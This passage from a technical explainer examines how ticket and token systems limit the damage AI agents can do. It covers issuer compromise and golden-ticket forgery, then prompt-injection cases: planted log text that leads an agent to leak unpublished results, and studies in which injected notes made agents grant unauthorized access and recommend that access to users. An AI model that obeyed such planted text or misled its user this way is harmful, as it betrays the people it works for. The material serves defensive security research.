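| 25 August | Cloudflare disables its Drift user account and revokes the related secrets |
| 28 August | Google reports that attackers also used tokens for Drift Email, which it has now revoked |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

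The tokens for Salesforce remained usable for about 12 days after the first known misuse. Most of that time probably passed before anyone decided to revoke them, and the revocation window only starts with that decision. Shorter access token lifetimes would have helped little, because the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens, which they could have used to get new access tokens. As with a renewable Kerberos ticket, the issuer could not refuse renewal until the theft was known.

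The theft of Cloudflare's support cases took less time than the five-minute clock tolerance common in Kerberos. To prevent it, Salesforce would have had to refuse the calls as they arrived. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of network addresses, while the attackers connected from rented cloud servers and the anonymity network Tor. Checking the caller's address could have blocked those connections, although attackers with access to Drift's own cloud systems might have managed to send their calls from there.

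Revoking the Salesforce tokens also left other access in place. Salesloft later replaced the client keys that it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. But Salesloft couldn't cancel the API keys that some customers used to connect Drift to other companies' products, so each customer had to revoke those with the other company. Customers had little reason to hurry, because Salesloft's 20 August notice told them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) reports, didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens.

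The attackers also searched the copied data for passwords and cloud access keys, and revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel those. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the support cases taken from its account. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them.

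## What happens when the issuer is down or compromised?

When a ticket issuer goes down, agents can keep using the tickets they hold until those tickets expire, but no new agent can start. A compromised issuer does far more damage, because whoever has its key can make valid tickets in anyone's name. They can often do this on their own machine, so the issuer may have no record of the tickets.

### When the issuer is unreachable

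Organisations guard against outages by running several copies of the KDC. MIT's *Installing KDCs* recommends a primary KDC and replicas. The primary has the only writable copy of the database of principals and keys, and the replicas receive a fresh copy at regular intervals. Logins and ticket requests only read the database, so the replicas can handle them while the primary is down. But nobody can change the database until the primary returns or an administrator promotes a replica.

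This is more of a problem for agents than for staff. If each agent has its own Kerberos identity, the laboratory registers 25 a minute, and it can't register any while the primary is down, though it could prepare a stock of identities in advance. The laboratory also can't cut off an agent at the KDC, because that also requires changing the database. Oracle's *System Administration Guide* points out that even changes made before the failure may be missing from the replicas. If the primary sends updates hourly and fails just before one is due, the replicas may keep issuing tickets to an agent that an administrator cut off 50 minutes earlier.

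All the KDCs may also become unreachable at once, for instance because attackers flood them with requests or disrupt the network. Neuman and colleagues say that Kerberos does not solve such attacks, and that a successful one can deny people the other services that rely on Kerberos logins. How soon the laboratory's 1,000 agents stop then depends on how long their tickets last:

| Time since the KDCs failed | Agents still working with whole-task tickets | Agents still working with ten-minute tickets |
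|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 875 | 500 |
| 10 minutes | 750 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 500 | 0 |
| 40 minutes | 0 | 0 |

With whole-task tickets, the number falls only because agents finish and the laboratory can't replace them. The table assumes that agents start at a steady rate, renew all four tickets together and lose access exactly when the tickets expire. The services' clock tolerance could give them up to five more minutes. Long tickets let agents keep working without the issuer, which helps during an outage but also slows down the withdrawal of access.

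If the outage outlasts the agents' ticket-granting tickets, every interrupted agent needs a new login afterwards. In a laboratory where the launching program holds the long-term keys, that program must log them all in again.

### When the policy service is unreachable

If a policy service decides every call, its failure affects all the agents within seconds, because each agent makes a call about every four seconds. Each tool server must then refuse all calls, allow all calls or rely on saved decisions.

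Refusing all calls while the policy service is down protects the data but stops the agents' work. A five-minute outage would hold up about 75,000 calls. Allowing all calls keeps the agents working, but it gives attackers a reason to cause an outage, since flooding the policy service would switch off the checks. The risk is smaller if the tool servers also require tickets, because the task ceiling in the ticket still applies.

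Saved decisions only help with requests that the policy service has already answered, and those answers may be out of date. Suppose the agent investigating run 812 posted a progress note in the team's channel at 14:05, and the messaging service saved the approval. If the policy service then failed, the saved approval would still let the agent post unpublished results there at 14:27, even though a visitor had joined at 14:10. During an outage, the laboratory could reasonably let agents search logs with only their tickets, but refuse messages and deletions until the policy service returns.

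A policy service that tracks what agents have read is also harder to replicate. Suppose one copy approves an agent's request to read unpublished results at 14:20, and ten seconds later another copy has to judge a message from the same agent. The second copy must already have a record of the read. Hourly updates are too infrequent for this, and making the copies agree before each answer slows down every check.

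### Forging tickets with the issuer's key

Replicating a KDC makes it more reliable but gives attackers more machines to steal the database from. Each replica holds the whole database, and under MIT's instructions, administrators also copy the file containing the database's master key to each one. They can omit that file, but then someone must type in the master key every time the KDC restarts, so if it reboots at night, it stays down until someone does. MIT therefore recommends running KDCs on dedicated machines with limited access.

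An attacker needs only the key of the ticket-granting service (Kg in the earlier example), not the whole database. In Active Directory, Microsoft's login and directory system for company networks, this key belongs to an account named krbtgt. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense explains that anyone who has the key can forge ticket-granting tickets for any account. These forgeries are called golden tickets.

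Forged ticket-granting tickets work because the KDC doesn't need a record of the tickets it has issued. It accepts a ticket if it can decrypt it with Kg and the contents pass its checks, and a forger who has Kg can make a ticket that does both. The forger chooses the name, session key, expiry time and any group memberships, so neither a task ceiling nor proof of possession offers any protection. Changing the impersonated user's password doesn't help either, because the forger never used it.

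A golden ticket can still leave a clue, because its holder has to ask the KDC for service tickets. The KDC then receives a request from someone who apparently never logged in. Personal notes published as *golden ticket and krbtgt compromise* suggest looking for this pattern, which requires logs from all the KDCs because the login may have happened at a different one. But many attacks on Active Directory are hard to detect because they use legitimate functions and produce the same log entries as normal activity, according to government guidance reported by SecurityWeek.

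A thief who has a service's own key may leave no clue. With Kd, the key that the database shares with the KDC, the thief can make service tickets for the database without contacting the KDC. A thief who copies the KDC's key database gets every service's key.

### Why Active Directory's key must change twice

Active Directory accepts tickets made with either the current krbtgt password or the previous one, according to ADSecurity's *Active Directory Security Tip #8*. This lets an administrator change the password without cancelling everyone's tickets. But after one change, the stolen key is the previous key and still works, so the administrator has to change the password again.

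Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires a ten-hour wait between the two password changes. Ten hours is the default maximum life of a ticket, so by then every genuine ticket made with the old key should have expired. *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice (CM0050)* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds that the first change needs time to reach every KDC in a large network. It also warns that the procedure invalidates the tickets of all applications that depend on Active Directory, and that computers not running Windows may be unable to get new tickets until their old ones expire.

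The thief can keep forging tickets during the wait between the two changes. Shorter ticket lifetimes shorten that wait. If the laboratory limits tickets to one hour, it can make the second change after a little over an hour, provided the first has reached every KDC.

Microsoft cautions that resetting the key alone will probably not keep out an attacker who has already succeeded once. An attacker who still controls a KDC can copy the new key.

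### What Bellovin and Merritt found

Two researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories published an early critique of Kerberos. Bellovin and Merritt (1991), in *Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System*, examined version 4 and the drafts of version 5. They thought that Kerberos would make almost any network safer, but that organisations were adopting it outside MIT too soon. Version 5 dealt with several of their objections:

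| Weakness they described | Version 5 |
|---|---|
| An attacker can replay an authenticator while it is fresh, and MIT never built the planned cache | Services must keep a replay cache or use another suitable protection |
| Anyone can request a reply encrypted with a user's key and use it to test password guesses | Pre-authentication can prevent such requests, but each realm decides whether to require it |
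| A client and a service use one key for many sessions | They can agree on a new key for each session |
| Nothing inside an encrypted message shows its type, so one type might pass for another | Each encrypted message contains a label for its type |

One objection to Kerberos that still applies is that it requires trust in the server that sets the clocks, as well as in the KDC, the client and the service.

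They also argued that Kerberos suits a person at a workstation better than one computer contacting another, because an ordinary computer has nowhere safe to store keys. At MIT, only one person used a workstation at a time, and Kerberos tried to erase the keys when that person logged out. On a shared computer, an attacker can be logged in while other users' keys are in memory. A machine that runs hundreds of agents has the same weakness, and agents that act as services also need long-term keys.

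### The stolen Microsoft signing key

Token systems have the same central weakness. In May and June 2023, attackers read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts by signing their own tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, a group it links to China.

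Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It should not have worked for government mailboxes, but Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating its token-checking software to distinguish them. The stolen key could therefore open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

A 2021 outage helps explain why a Microsoft key from 2016 still worked in 2023. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand and planned to retire this one in March 2021. But after a major cloud outage that year, linked to the manual process, it stopped replacing the keys altogether. It also had no automatic warning for old keys.

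The State Department discovered the intrusion through a log of access to individual emails. It paid extra for the log and had written its own rule to search it for unusual activity. The rule raised alerts on 16 June, the day after staff first noticed anomalies. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took about ten days to establish that the attackers were using tokens its identity system had never issued. In March 2024, after considering 46 hypotheses, Microsoft still didn't know how the attackers had obtained the signing key.

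The laboratory could expect the same difficulty if someone stole its issuer's key. Forged tickets would appear at the results database and the GPU cluster, perhaps under a real researcher's name, but not in the issuer's log, which would contain only genuine tickets.

### The Entra ID actor tokens

*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, through which an attacker could impersonate other organisations' users without stealing any key. Microsoft's own services used undocumented credentials called actor tokens to act for users when contacting one another. Each token lasted 24 hours and let its holder act as any user at the service it was meant for.

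An older interface to the directory didn't properly check which organisation a token came from (CVE-2025-55241). With a genuine token from a test account, Mollema could have acted as any user, including an administrator with full control, in almost every organisation that used Entra ID.

Actor tokens also lacked most of the safeguards that limit damage. Microsoft didn't log the tokens it issued and couldn't revoke them before they expired, and the tokens bypassed customers' access rules. The older interface didn't log reads, so an attacker could have copied an organisation's directory without leaving a record. Changes usually left log entries, but these looked like the work of a real administrator.

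Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide within three days. Microsoft later stopped outside applications from requesting actor tokens for that interface. It found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but customers could not check this themselves because they had no log of reads.

In both cases a service accepted a token that should not have worked there. The laboratory should therefore test whether its services reject correctly signed tokens that come from the wrong issuer or are meant for another service or organisation.

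### Reducing the damage from a stolen key

A hardware security module can prevent an attacker from copying the issuer's key by signing tokens internally and never releasing the key. An intruder can then forge tokens only while they control the issuer. Bellovin and Merritt proposed a similar device for Kerberos. They acknowledged that someone who controls the attached computer could make the device create bogus tickets, but considered this far less serious than losing the key. The device could also keep a log that the computer can't alter. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that such hardware may not be practical at the largest scale, but this limit is unlikely to matter to a laboratory whose issuer handles 7 requests a second.

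The Board also recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. A stolen key then stops working even if nobody notices the theft. But each replacement could cause an outage, so operators need to monitor the process.

With **split signing**, no machine can sign a token alone. The laboratory could divide the key among three machines so that signing requires any two of them. An attacker would then have to compromise two machines. If each machine is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, at least two are available 99.9997% of the time. If all three had to sign, availability would drop to 99.7%, or more than two hours of downtime a month.

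Splitting the key makes each token slower to issue, and it helps only if every machine checks the request independently. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the program that forwards requests can get all three machines to sign. The machines should also run different software or have different administrators, because otherwise one mistake could expose them all. The method suits signed tokens better than Kerberos tickets, because each Kerberos service must hold the complete key it shares with the KDC.

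**Separate issuers** limit which systems a stolen key can compromise. The laboratory could run one issuer for research systems and another for payroll. A thief with the research key couldn't forge a payroll ticket, as long as payroll rejects tickets from the research issuer. Mollema thinks it unlikely that the actor-token attack could have crossed from Microsoft's public cloud into its national clouds, because those sign tokens with their own keys. However, the laboratory would have more issuers to run, replicate and protect. Agents that need both systems also require some trust between the issuers, which gives an attacker a possible route from one to the other.

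Some large cloud companies divide authority even further. According to the Board, Amazon's cloud service gives each customer separate keys for each user or role. The caller signs each request with a key derived from these, and the signature authorises only that one action. Oracle's cloud requires each customer to sign requests with its own key pair. Neither company relies on bearer tokens for these requests, so an attacker has no token to copy and replay.

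**Comparing logs** can reveal forged tokens. After attackers broke into its systems in 2009, Google redesigned its identity system so that, wherever possible, it gives each credential a unique identifier and records it in a database when issuing it. A service that checks this database can reject a forged token even if the signature is valid. But it has to check at every access, so the laboratory would need 250 lookups a second and could no longer verify tokens offline. The Board notes that this method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

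The laboratory could instead have its four services send the issuer, once a minute, a digest of each token they accept. A token that the issuer never recorded would then be detected within about a minute. The services would still not depend on the issuer during an outage, but the laboratory would detect a forgery only after the attacker had gained access. The laboratory should also store the record of issued tokens on a separate machine where nobody can alter old entries. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the issuer could add the forged tokens to the record.

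Capability tokens can remove the central issuer. In the design by Subramanian and Sengupta, users sign the first grants themselves, so no single key can sign for everyone. Someone who steals one user's key can misuse only that user's permissions, and agents can keep delegating even when a central machine is down.

The design spreads the risk across many keys that may be less well protected, since researchers' laptops are easier to break into than a guarded issuer. It may also rely on a public directory to link identities to keys, and an attacker who took over the directory could substitute their own keys. Because such tokens are hard to revoke, Subramanian and Sengupta conclude that in most cases services should check online whether a token is still valid, and accept the delay. The laboratory would then depend on a central service again, but that service could only approve or cancel grants,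 not create them.

### If attackers capture the policy service

An attacker who captures the policy service can approve any call, but still needs to use a working credential, for example by manipulating one of the laboratory's agents. An attacker who has the issuer's key can forge tickets for a made-up agent, researcher and task.

| | Captured issuer | Captured policy service |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can do | Create valid tickets for anyone | Approve or refuse any call it receives |
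| What the attacker still needs | A connection to the services | A valid credential |
| What the attacker can observe | Who requests access to which service | The details of every call |
| What remains after the laboratory regains control | Forged tickets, until they expire or the key changes | Saved approvals, until they expire |

A compromised policy service reveals more about the work than a compromised issuer, because it receives the arguments of all 600 calls in a task. It is also easier to repair. Once the laboratory restores the correct rules and clears any saved approvals, the next decision is sound. If the issuer's key is stolen, every service that trusts that key has to stop accepting it.

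Using both a ticket issuer and a per-call policy service can limit the damage if either is compromised, provided they run on separate machines with different administrators. A compromised policy service can't approve anything the ticket doesn't allow, because each tool server also checks the ticket. To protect against a compromised issuer, the policy service needs its own record of each task, made when the task starts and not copied from the ticket. It can then refuse any call made with a forged ticket unless the ticket names a real task and the call stays within that task's limits. Services that rely on tickets alone, such as the example laboratory's log store, don't get this protection.

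## What does a ticket protect when the agent has been manipulated?

A ticket limits the harm a manipulated agent can do, but it doesn't prevent the manipulation or the misuse of access the ticket grants. If planted text manipulates the laboratory's agent, the agent still can't get into payroll, because it has no ticket for it, but it can post unpublished results in a channel that its ticket covers.

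Defences against theft, such as early expiry and proof of a key, don't help when an agent has been manipulated. The agent has its own ticket and key, and the harness signs each call correctly. Only the reason for the request is wrong, and neither the ticket nor the authenticator records it. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) makes a similar point about bearer tokens, which can show that a program may use a resource but show little about whether a particular action is appropriate.

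### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew of this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a billing file, which customers were not allowed to change. If a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

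Hossen (2026) explains in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that the compiler got its permission from one party and the file's name from another, and never checked that the two belonged together. An agent can make the same mistake. Suppose an attacker puts an instruction in a data file's name, and the name appears in an error message in the log of run 812. The instruction is to attach the unpublished results to the next status message so that a supplier's engineers can trace the fault. The agent is allowed to read the results table and to post in a channel that those engineers can see, so it reads the results and posts them there.

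| | Hardy's compiler | The laboratory's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | To write to the billing file | To read the results table and post in one channel |
| Who chooses how to use it | A user, by naming a file | An attacker, through text in a log |
| Harm | The compiler overwrites the billing file | The supplier receives unpublished results |

Surapani and colleagues describe the planted text as borrowing the user's authority. They also note that a service can both need protection and be a source of attacks. The agent's ticket for the log store protects the logs from strangers, but it does not establish who wrote their contents.

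Capability systems fix the compiler's problem by combining a file's name and the permission to use it into a single item. The user must then give the compiler permission to write to the output file, and has no such permission for the billing file. This works if the program keeps track of what each permission is for. A language model reads the researcher's request and the log as text in the same context, so it may use a permission it got from the researcher for the attacker's purpose.

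### AgentDojo and the limits of choosing tools early

Researchers usually test defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated services that includes an office workspace, a travel agency and a bank. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a different account, to make 629 tests. In each test, a tool returns data containing the attacker's text. The benchmark measures whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met.

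One attack message, which gave the correct names of the user and the model, succeeded in 47.7% of tests against GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The success rate fell to 7.5% when the model had to choose its tools before reading any outside data and could use no others afterwards. This defence worked largely because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing.

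The defence resembles a set of tickets fixed at the start and shares two weaknesses with it. It fails when the agent has to read something before anyone can know which tools the task requires. It also fails when the tools the task requires are enough to carry out the attack, which was true of 17% of the tests.

Newer models resist such attacks better. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 leading models with 272,000 attacks, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Low rates make it harder to evaluate a permission system, because an attack that the model ignores doesn't test the system. *Bounded Agents* therefore includes a test that inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had been manipulated.

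### Narrow tickets compared with broad ones

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested tickets themselves. The experiment used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and five small open models. Each model read material containing an attack and then chose its next action. Hagverdiyev's software saved that request and sent exactly the same one to four versions of the service:

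| Version | Limits on actions and resources | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| Broad token | None | None |
| Narrow token | Those the task needs | None |
| Narrow token with DPoP | Those the task needs | Proof that the caller holds the key |
| Narrow token with a policy service | Those the task needs | A separate program makes the decision |

The models produced 6,374 valid decisions after reading the attacks, and 2,054 of these were requests outside the task. The service that accepted broad tokens carried out 1,649 of these requests, and the rest failed for other reasons. With broad tokens, the rate of harmful actions ranged from 8.9% for the most resistant model to 37.8% for the least resistant. The three narrow versions carried out no requests outside the task and refused none that the task permitted.

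Any correctly built service would also have scored zero, because Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions by hand for each scenario and counted only actions outside them, which such a service would refuse. The comparison between the narrow versions is more informative. It shows that a ticket protected the service as well as a policy service did for limits that someone can state in advance. DPoP added nothing because nobody had stolen a token.

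### Misuse of permitted access

None of those narrow services would stop the leak from run 812 if the ticket allowed the agent to read the table and post in the channel. In an earlier trial by Hagverdiyev, an agent with narrow permissions paid a legitimate bill twice. The ticket allowed the agent to pay that bill, and the second payment looked the same as the first. Neuman's accept-once restriction would have stopped the second payment.

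Per-call rules have the same weakness if they don't consider why the agent is acting. *NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policy into rules that software applies to each tool call. In its tests on AgentDojo's bank, the benchmark recorded no successful attacks, but injected text still diverted payments to payees the user already knew. In a travel task, an agent sent the user's passport and card numbers to an email address the user had named in the request, and the written policy didn't forbid this.

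### How two harmless permissions make a leak

An agent that can both read the results table and post messages can leak confidential data, even though reading is harmless if it can't send anything out and posting is harmless if it knows nothing confidential. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The example agent has all three once the supplier's engineers can read its channel, even though its ceiling allows only what the investigation needs.

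An issuer can refuse such combinations only if it keeps a record of the tickets it has already granted. Suppose the agent gets its ticket for the results table at 14:00 and requests a messaging ticket at 14:20. Each request is reasonable alone. But if an outside company runs the messaging service and issues its own tokens, the laboratory's issuer may never receive the second request. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Fifty permissions form 1,225 pairs, and a leak may need three permissions rather than two.

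An agent can leak data without using a messaging tool. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that can process records either locally or with a hosted service. Using the hosted service discloses the records to another organisation, even if the agent requests only a summary. Permission to read a document therefore shouldn't automatically include permission to send its contents to another tool.

Noyan's rules against dangerous pairs of permissions blocked many legitimate tasks when applied before the start. Of the 57 tasks the rules blocked, 56 never used both permissions in the forbidden pair. For example, one rule removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files. Everyone in the data department could read such files, so the rule blocked 28 tasks there that needed the web but no uploaded file.

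Those 56 tasks could have continued if the system had removed one permission only after the agent used the other, much as Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet does. Noyan hasn't tested that version. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined permissions among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

### Persuading the agent to ask for more

An issuer that grants whatever the agent requests provides little protection against manipulation. Suppose the laboratory's issuer gives the agent any ticket the researcher could get. An attacker who wants payroll records only has to make the agent ask for a payroll ticket first. The issuer authenticates the agent, finds that the request is genuine and issues the ticket. The attack takes one extra exchange and leaves an entry in the issuer's log.

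Hossen tested whether agents would obtain access that their users hadn't requested. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 and controlled a web browser where the user was logged in. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page said that an access review was blocking the work, linked to the review, and recommended the "default positive option". That option gave another company's program access to the user's account. In the other, the note led the agent to register an outside address that would receive the account's billing events.

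The agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 runs without a defence. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, none of 92 runs attempted it. Adding an instruction that only the user's task could authorize access helped somewhat, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the access in 7 of 10 runs.

Hossen then had the service compare each request with limits fixed before the agent started. In the 70 attack runs with this check, the service rejected all 103 requests the agents sent, including retries after a refusal. In another 73 runs, the user's task did name the action, and the service allowed it every time.

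These limits had to name the account as well as the outside program. In one test, the user authorized access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page showed a request for access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in none of eight. A limit that named only the outside program would have allowed the wrong approvals.

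The 73 successes came from one note per scenario, on test pages Hossen built for the purpose, so they don't show that such attacks always work. With a less direct note in small print on another version of the pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the access in 4 of 10 runs. Success rates on AgentDojo were low, but a model that resists a benchmark's standard attacks may still follow the successful note, because it looked like an ordinary step in the user's work and never told the agent to ignore its task.

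### Limits set before the task or during it

A person or a template can set an agent's limits before the task starts, or a model can adjust them as the agent learns more. The second method handles tasks that nobody can plan in advance. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in an email, nobody can tell whether the agent will need to send a message until it reads the email.

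*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such tasks that applies rules to the name and arguments of every tool call. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as tool results arrive. Conventional software then checks whether each change would allow anything new. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the agent's access, but someone must approve any change that widens it, unless the operator has set an answer in advance.

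On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent less useful, even though the test automatically approved every request for wider access. An issuer that grants every request adds little if the agent writes the requests, but in Progent a separate call to the model writes them. That call compares the tool results with the user's task, and in these tests it seldom proposed what the attacker wanted. The protection depends on the attacker being unable to mislead that call too.

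Of Progent's automatic settings, refusing all wider access gave the lowest attack rate. But keeping the initial rules unchanged gave a higher attack rate than updating them and approving every change, probably because fixed rules can't become narrower. For example, if the agent learns that the user's name on a messaging service is "alice", Progent can stop the agent from messaging anyone else. A ticket issued at the start would still allow messages to everyone.

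Even a 1% success rate may be too high. Willison regards stopping 95% of attacks as a failing grade in web security. An attacker who can try 100 messages, each with an independent 1% chance of working, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system, CapScope, sets the maximum permissions before any agent reads the project's files. A model receives only the user's request and the names of the files, and proposes which files and commands the task needs. Conventional software checks the proposal and freezes it. Each sub-agent then gets a smaller set of permissions for its part of the work, and the software checks every call against that set.

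The CapScope evaluation used five small programs, each with one bug. One agent ran the tests, another edited the code, a third checked the repair and a fourth coordinated them. The attacks were instructions that appeared in places such as documentation, code comments and test output. Following them meant taking actions that looked normal, such as changing a project file.

| Limits | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
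|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A general list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| Separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

In the third row, which matters most for tickets, a ceiling written for the task before any attack arrived still let 44% of the attacks succeed. The repair required editing source files, so the shared permissions let every agent edit them, including the one that had read a malicious test result. With separate permissions, only the agent responsible for editing could change the files. An issuer could create the same separation by giving each sub-agent its own ticket.

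All three attacks that got past CapScope were in a file of instructions that the coordinating agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence how a model describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions the sub-agent receives, though never beyond the ceiling. For a task it runs every day, the laboratory could avoid this by having the template divide the permissions as well, for example by letting one agent read raw logs and another post messages. But if the first agent includes the attacker's instruction in its report, the second may follow it, so the report should contain fixed fields, such as an error code, rather than free text.

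Permissions should also end when the work that needs them ends. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that planted text could tell an agent to wait for a later task with more useful tools. Giving each task new tickets doesn't prevent this if the agent still remembers the text, so the laboratory should also clear the agent's context between tasks. Within a task, according to Rashidi, a system called PORTICO cancels a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it is complete, so a malicious log line that the agent reads afterwards can't get it to use that permission.

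### Making the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, aims to prevent untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. One model writes a short program from the user's request before it sees any data. A separate model extracts values, such as a date or an address, from the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks rules before each tool call. For example, the rules could allow the agent to email an address the user gave but not one from a log.

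*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. Progent completed 59 in the same comparison. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also found that every attack failed when CaMeL's rules were on, but the system completed far fewer tasks. Planning in advance wasn't enough without rules about where data could go, since 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model when the rules were off.

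Part of the lost usefulness comes from the way models work with CaMeL. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases with a newer model, MiniMax-M2.7, in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the model stopped after at most two tool calls, usually after fetching the information but before doing what the user had asked. A model better suited to writing complete programs might recover some of the lost usefulness without weakening the rules. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output before it sees any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes adding this information to every tool's description, a modest job that a developer does once.

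The separation fails when the user in effect lets a file's author direct the agent. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With the rules off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained, including the attacker's instructions.

The experiments therefore provide different amounts of evidence for tickets:

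| Experiment | Where the limit applies | Could a ticket carry the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hagverdiyev | In the token and at the service | Yes, two of the versions used only tokens |
| Hossen | At the service, from a list fixed for the task | Yes, if it named the program and the account |
| Bouras and colleagues | At each call, in the harness | Yes, with one ticket for each sub-agent |
| Shi and colleagues | At each call, with rules that change | Only the initial rules |
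| CaMeL | At each call, from the source of each value | No, because the values don't exist when the task starts |

### What narrow limits cost

The experiments partly support the objection that narrow permissions stop useful work. CapScope completed four fewer repairs than agents with no limits. In two of its seven failures, the initial limits omitted permission to edit a file that needed changing. In two more, the agent that ran the tests found the right correction but had no permission to make it, and no agent passed the job to the one that did. In the other three, the agents had working code but ran out of time. CapScope also took more than twice as long on average, partly because agents kept retrying actions that the software had refused.

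In Noyan's study, which set permissions from written task descriptions, the department limits and the trained classifier together withheld something necessary more often, in 23% of tasks. Better judgement alone may not solve this, because many of the permissions were too broad. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the unnecessary risk that remained, because it covered both harmless and confidential records. In a trial, Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed rule. This reduced the share of tasks in which the classifier withheld something necessary from 21% to 18% and made the permissions it granted more accurate.

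The wording of a request also affects how often the user has to step in. Hossen's check refuses any address, even a legitimate one, that appears only on a web page, so a user who asks the agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide must repeat the request and include the address. Hagverdiyev describes PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the user's request and asks the user about anything else. It handled 71 of 100 tasks without asking, and all 100 after the researchers made the requests more precise.

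The objection is fairly weak for the laboratory's investigations. The system creates each task from a template, so one person can spend an afternoon getting the permissions right for 36,000 agents a day. The objection is much stronger for a personal assistant that gets a different, loosely worded request every time.

### Asking a person to decide

When a task needs more access than its limits allow, the system can ask a person. In Progent's tests, no attacks succeeded when people reviewed the initial rules and every change that widened the agent's access. Only 6% of the proposed changes widened access, so Shi and colleagues consider the burden on reviewers low. The burden would be heavy for the laboratory if the rules changed after every call and 6% of the changes needed approval. Each agent would then make 36 requests in 40 minutes, and all the agents together would make 15 a second.

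Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse involving 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. People respond to that burden by switching the controls off or approving without reading, as NIST warned.

A manipulated agent can also mislead the user. In Hossen's experiment, the service blocked the access grant in 53 runs, but in 49 of them the agent's final report recommended that the user approve it, passing on the attacker's note as the agent's own advice. PAuth has a related weakness. In its tests, all 634 malicious calls triggered a request for the user's permission, so the attacks failed only if the user refused.

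The laboratory should therefore have the issuer write the approval request from the researcher's original task and the exact access requested, without the agent's explanation. It should also keep these requests rare. About 1,500 agents start each hour. If 23% of them lacked a permission they needed, as in Noyan's study, researchers would face about 345 requests an hour. If a good template reduced the share to 1%, they would face 15 and could read each one properly.

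## Can tickets ration compute?

A ticket can set a limit on how much computing time an agent may use, but it can't record how much the agent has used, so some other component has to keep that count. If the agent can run jobs in several places, those places have to share one count, which makes them depend on a central service again.

The ceiling suggested earlier for run 812 lets the agent start up to three approved jobs, and the GPU cluster counts them. This limits the number of jobs but not their size. The agent can use one of its 600 calls to start a job that occupies 100 GPUs for a day, which is 2,400 GPU-hours.

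### Why compute needs an amount

Reading a file doesn't use it up, so an agent's permission to read it can be a plain yes or no. Permission to use compute has to include an amount, because a GPU-hour (one GPU working for one hour) can be used only once.

The agent also keeps using compute after the access decision. When the cluster accepts a job at 14:21, neither the ticket issuer nor a policy service can predict with certainty how long the job will run, so the cluster has to measure the job's use and stop the job at the limit.

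Jobs can also outlast the agent that started them. A budget of 20 GPU-hours lasts two and a half hours on eight GPUs, but the example agent works for only 40 minutes. Its jobs may still need to read data and save results after its tickets have expired.

### Accounts and cheques

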